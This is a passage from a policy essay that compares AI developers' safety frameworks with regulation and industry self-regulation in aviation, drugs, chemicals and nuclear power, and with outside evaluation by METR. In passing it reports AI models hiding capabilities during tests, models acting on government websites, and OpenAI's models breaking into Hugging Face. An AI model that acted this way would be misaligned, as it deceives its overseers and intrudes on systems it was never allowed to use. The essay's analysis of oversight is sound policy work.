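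Aviation regulators can act quickly. In April 2018, a fan blade broke in an engine on a Southwest Airlines flight, and the debris killed one passenger. Three days later, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the fan blades of the most heavily used engines of that type within 20 days.

The framework doesn't require anyone to record the chatbot death, look for similar ones or tell an outsider. OpenAI can act voluntarily, and Europe's code may require a report, though SB 53 usually won't.

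After a single death, the three older systems mostly require somebody to find out what happened, and none automatically takes the product off the market. Regulators collect reports precisely because each one is weak evidence, so the fact that a single death is poor evidence about a widely used chatbot is not a reason against reporting it.

### How far the comparison holds

Engineers can run a valve thousands of times and count its failures, and testing doesn't change how the valve behaves. They can't run repeated trials of an AI-assisted epidemic. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved by learning from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible and a model might conceal what it can do during tests.

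Regulators have set safety requirements before without knowing how likely accidents were. American officials couldn't calculate the probability of an accident when they licensed the first power reactors, so they assumed the worst plausible case and required several layers of protection. The FAA still requires particular design features for evacuation equipment because it can't work out meaningful probabilities. AI developers could similarly require that no single failure lead to catastrophe. If a jailbreak got past a model's training, for example, a separate filter would have to stop the request.

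Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem for the comparison, because attackers adapt to safeguards. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but excludes sabotage. Aviation's numbers would therefore be a poor model for a threshold on biological weapons.

The methods regulated industries use suit a chatbot's effects on its own users much better than they suit catastrophic risks. These users are not usually trying to defeat the safeguards, and there are enough conversations for a developer to measure how often the model responds dangerously. OpenAI has already estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent. The AI industry's lack of failure data is a good reason to treat catastrophes differently from aircraft faults. Smaller harms do produce data, so this is a weak reason to leave them out.

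The permitted failure rate would have to reflect the scale of use. If people had a billion conversations a day with a product, a failure rate of one in a billion would still mean about one failure a day.

General-purpose models also have no defined use, whereas the FDA approves a drug for a particular condition and HSE judges the risk of a particular activity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for frontier models, whose abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and the software around them. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

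Britain's Health and Safety Executive usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who lives at a fixed distance from a chemical plant. It applies different criteria to schools and hospitals because the people there are more vulnerable. An AI developer could assess some risks in a similar way, without first listing every possible use of its model. For example, it could test the model against a hypothetical 15-year-old in a mental health crisis who talks to it every night.

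Cause is harder to establish for a chatbot than for a broken fan blade. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had a billion users, that rate would mean 90,000 suicides among them each year, even if the chatbot had no effect. A developer couldn't investigate every such death, and trying would intrude on many private conversations. The drug rule avoids much of this difficulty because companies mainly report cases that patients, doctors or others bring to them. An AI rule could similarly apply when a family, doctor or police force tells the developer that its product may have contributed to a death.

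The FAA's rule for modified aircraft would be easy to apply to AI models, even though models change faster. A manufacturer that changes a certified aircraft must at least consider how the change affects the existing safety assessment. Sometimes a short statement that the old assessment still applies is enough. OpenAI could require a similar written check for its fine-tuned models with very little effort.

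### What strict rules cost

Approval before sale has the clearest drawback, because patients who would benefit from a drug have to wait for it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers dispute how much of the fall it caused. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA because people were dying while promising drugs were still in trials. The agency later began approving some drugs on early evidence, which risks approving drugs that don't work. Makena, which the FDA approved this way in 2011 to prevent premature births, failed in a larger trial, and the agency didn't withdraw its approval until 2023.

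The FDA's strictness has also prevented a disaster. In the early 1960s one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up the approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, few of them American.

Nuclear regulation shows how caution about one technology can increase the harm from another. In 1980, the NRC's advisers cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, just over a year's output from a large plant. Their upper limit for a nuclear plant with the same output was 10 delayed cancer deaths. If a strict rule delays a reactor and a coal plant runs in its place, more people may die. Something similar could happen if a chatbot refused to discuss suicide at all and its users turned to a model with no safeguards.

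This kind of argument now has a lot of political support. President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. Announcing one of the proposals in 2026, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and speed up new reactors.

Most of these costs come from making a product wait for permission. Reporting a death within 15 days or telling a regulator about a defect within five working days does not delay a release. Reports can still lead to harm if regulators respond badly to them. After the 2004 warning on antidepressants, fewer young Americans received the drugs, and some researchers believe suicide attempts rose as a result, though others dispute this.

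## How self-regulation has performed in other industries

AI developers' frameworks are more like the codes that some industries have written for themselves than the rules that governments wrote for drugs, cars and aircraft. Researchers have measured what several of these industry codes achieved. The best studied is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which, like the frameworks, began with companies choosing their own targets and judging their own progress.

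### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry, because most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. Ten years later the association had not expelled a single member for failing to comply.

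King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They took the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. This might be because of the companies the programme attracted, since those that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join. When King and Lenox ran a second analysis that removed lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that analysis relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did, so it doesn't rule out an effect.

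Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tackled the same problem differently. They looked for something that would push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying, and used regulatory pressure on the company's other plants. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme too, although nothing else has changed there.

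Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

The size of that increase is uncertain. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana, which may not be true. The working paper used a smaller sample and mostly found no difference between members and non-members, though some versions of the analysis found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee. But neither research team found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average.

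King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code could make matters worse because membership makes good and bad companies look alike, which can protect poor performers from outside pressure. After 1990, companies outside the programme began improving faster, while members continued at their old pace. An AI safety framework could protect poor performers in the same way if customers and officials treated publishing one as evidence of care.

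### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller estimate, 0.66 accidents.

The larger estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. According to slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The model implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate of non-members. That is a large gap to attribute to selection, though more hazardous plants may well have been more likely to join. The estimate was significant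 only at the 10% level, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the companies' own interests are a good explanation. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and lawsuits, and that closer attention from managers can achieve a lot. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment and may bring no financial return. An AI developer has a similar reason to stop its agents breaking into other companies' servers, but less reason to make a chatbot less absorbing for a lonely teenager if the teenager would then use it less.

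The industry answered its critics in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme that third parties would verify. From 2005 every member needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after that change, using data from 821 plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

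One likely reason is that the certifiers examined a company's management system rather than its emissions, so a company could pass without reducing them. The auditors AI developers are now hiring could repeat this mistake if they check only that a company has a risk process and follows it.

### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a company's promise to police itself leads to better compliance. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy, companies could look for their own violations and report them in return for lower penalties. A company that did so was in effect promising to police itself.

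Plants were more likely to follow through on commitments to police themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because regular inspections make it risky to ignore a promise, while a company that promises something only to escape a specific threat may lose interest once the threat has passed. Plants with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were less likely to follow through.

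Darnall and Sides (2008), in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, pooled the results of earlier studies covering about 30,000 firms. Non-members improved their environmental performance by 7.7% more than members. In programmes whose members monitored themselves, the gap was 24%. Pooling makes the result less dependent on any one industry, but it doesn't correct for differences between companies that choose to join and those that don't if the original studies failed to do so. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), however, list studies that found some voluntary programmes quite effective at reducing pollution.

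### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power is a much better example for defenders of self-regulation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

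In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for oil companies. It reported that INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. Some were permanent staff and others were on loan from the industry, though not from the utility under inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on the report. INPO then graded the site from 1 (the best) to 5.

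Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, although INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer also saw the grades and charged less to cover plants with good grades.

INPO took years to gain this influence. According to a presentation hosted by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged it during its first five years. The turning point came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors had been reporting serious problems since 1984, including workers asleep on the job. When the owner failed to satisfy INPO, the NRC shut the plant down. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost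 their jobs.

American plants have since had far fewer emergency shutdowns, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO. Every utility joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem in studying self-regulation in concentrated industries in their working paper. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout. The evidence for INPO is therefore a detailed and plausible history, without the statistical comparisons that are part of the evidence against Responsible Care.

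INPO also has critics. The industry funds it, which the Union of Concerned Scientists considers a conflict of interest, and it keeps its reports confidential. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. POGO, a group that monitors the government, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that dozens of plants still lacked safety improvements that the NRC regarded as high priorities.

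Newer companies seem less convinced that they need INPO. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and most had never built a reactor. Meanwhile, the NRC's chairman was citing the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. Self-regulation may have worked partly because of government oversight, so reducing that oversight could weaken it.

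### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has the legal authority that INPO lacks, since no manufacturer can sell an airliner without FAA approval. But it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve technical work on its behalf. The Deepwater Horizon commission praised this arrangement as a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know about the change.

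The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had eventually delegated nearly 90% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that handled delegated certification, and an FAA office of 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a congressional committee published in 2020, 39% of respondents in these roles reported undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

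The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it depended on Boeing to tell it about the aircraft's problems. California is in a similar position under SB 53, because developers write the summaries and incident reports that the state receives. Delegation can still save a regulator from having to match an industry's expertise, and most aircraft certified this way have been very safe. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who does the certification work and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those people.

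### AI developers and the conditions for success

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit penalties, imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge each company. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective programmes have a way to negotiate new rules as conditions change. Revising an AI safety framework is therefore not a flaw in itself, but each AI developer can do so alone, whereas the members of INPO, the US nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, set standards together.

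The table compares the nuclear and chemical programmes with AI developers on four conditions that the research associates with success.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies, before certification | Leading AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for poor performance | Higher insurance costs, pressure on executives, possible shutdown | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | None from the industry; modest fines under state laws |
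| Inspection by informed outsiders | Peers from other utilities and government inspectors | Not required | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and, in a pilot, at OpenAI |
| Losses shared after one company's accident | Severe | Mainly damage to reputation | Mainly political so far |
| Credible threat of law | A regulator that can close plants | Environmental laws, but no duty to follow the codes | State laws, lawsuits and federal orders, but few routine inspections |

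#### Penalties

No industry body punished xAI when it exceeded its own limit on lying, and there is no public sign that any could have. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance on thresholds but does not grade its members as INPO does. Competitors may also be reluctant to punish one another because, as King and Lenox point out, American antitrust law limits the penalties they can agree on. The nuclear utilities had an advantage because regulation left them with little competition.

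Insurance could be easier to copy. An insurer that saw evaluators' findings could charge a careless developer more before anyone was hurt. But this would work only if the developer needed insurance and expected courts to hold it liable, and liability for many harms from AI is still unsettled.

#### Shared losses

One developer's incidents have had some consequences for the others. After Anthropic's models acted on government websites, federal officials demanded disclosure from every developer. But investors did not abandon the industry, and Anthropic's record share offering came only four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Customers who lose confidence in one developer can move to another, so an accident may even benefit the developer's rivals.

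A catastrophe caused by one developer's model would probably change this. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, governments might restrict every frontier developer, much as the accident at Three Mile Island set back the whole nuclear industry. This risk gives developers a common interest in preventing catastrophes, but a much weaker one in preventing deaths that happen one at a time. A single suicide after conversations with ChatGPT is unlikely to close Anthropic or Google. Self-regulation modelled on INPO would therefore tend to be as narrow in scope as the current frameworks, unless a regulator required more.

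Shared losses can also lead companies to protect their reputation instead of the public. King and Lenox note that the chemical association could help its members by improving the industry's image, whether or not pollution fell. The oil industry had a related problem before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because the American Petroleum Institute both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on its behalf. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

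#### The threat of law

This condition has changed most during 2026. SB 53 is in force and the Commerce Department issued its order in June, so developers have much more reason than they did in 2023 to fear what will happen if self-regulation fails.

Short and Toffel's results suggest that fear of a new law is a poor substitute for regular inspection. California can investigate complaints but does not routinely inspect developers. Their finding about explicit threats is also a reason to be cautious about the White House Accord, which companies signed three months after that order. But the factories they studied faced very different rules, so the finding justifies checking whether companies keep those promises, without assuming that they won't.

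#### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has let a METR team work inside the company, which goes further on outside inspection than the chemical industry's early programme did. The evaluators work for METR, unlike the Boeing employees who approved their own company's designs. METR will also publish its risk assessments, while INPO shows its reports only to the industry and regulators.

The arrangement is voluntary, though, and a developer that dislikes an assessment could make access harder next time. That would put evaluators under a milder version of the pressure that Boeing's employees reported. SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover evaluators employed by another organisation. METR may also struggle to keep its best people. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, but matching Anthropic's would be very expensive for a nonprofit.

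METR is also one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot. If both companies gave it similar access, it could judge them by the same standard and tell each board how its company compared with its rival. Executives receive this kind of comparison at INPO's private meeting, but no AI developer's leaders have yet had to face one. The auditors that companies have promised the White House they will hire could not make such a comparison if each auditor used different criteria.

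Even a good evaluator can't stop a release. INPO's inspectors knew about the problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for more than two years before the NRC shut it down, even though they had a regulator to go to. If METR judged one of Anthropic's models too dangerous and the company released it anyway, the Commerce Department might step in, as it did in June, but no law requires it to act on METR's findings.
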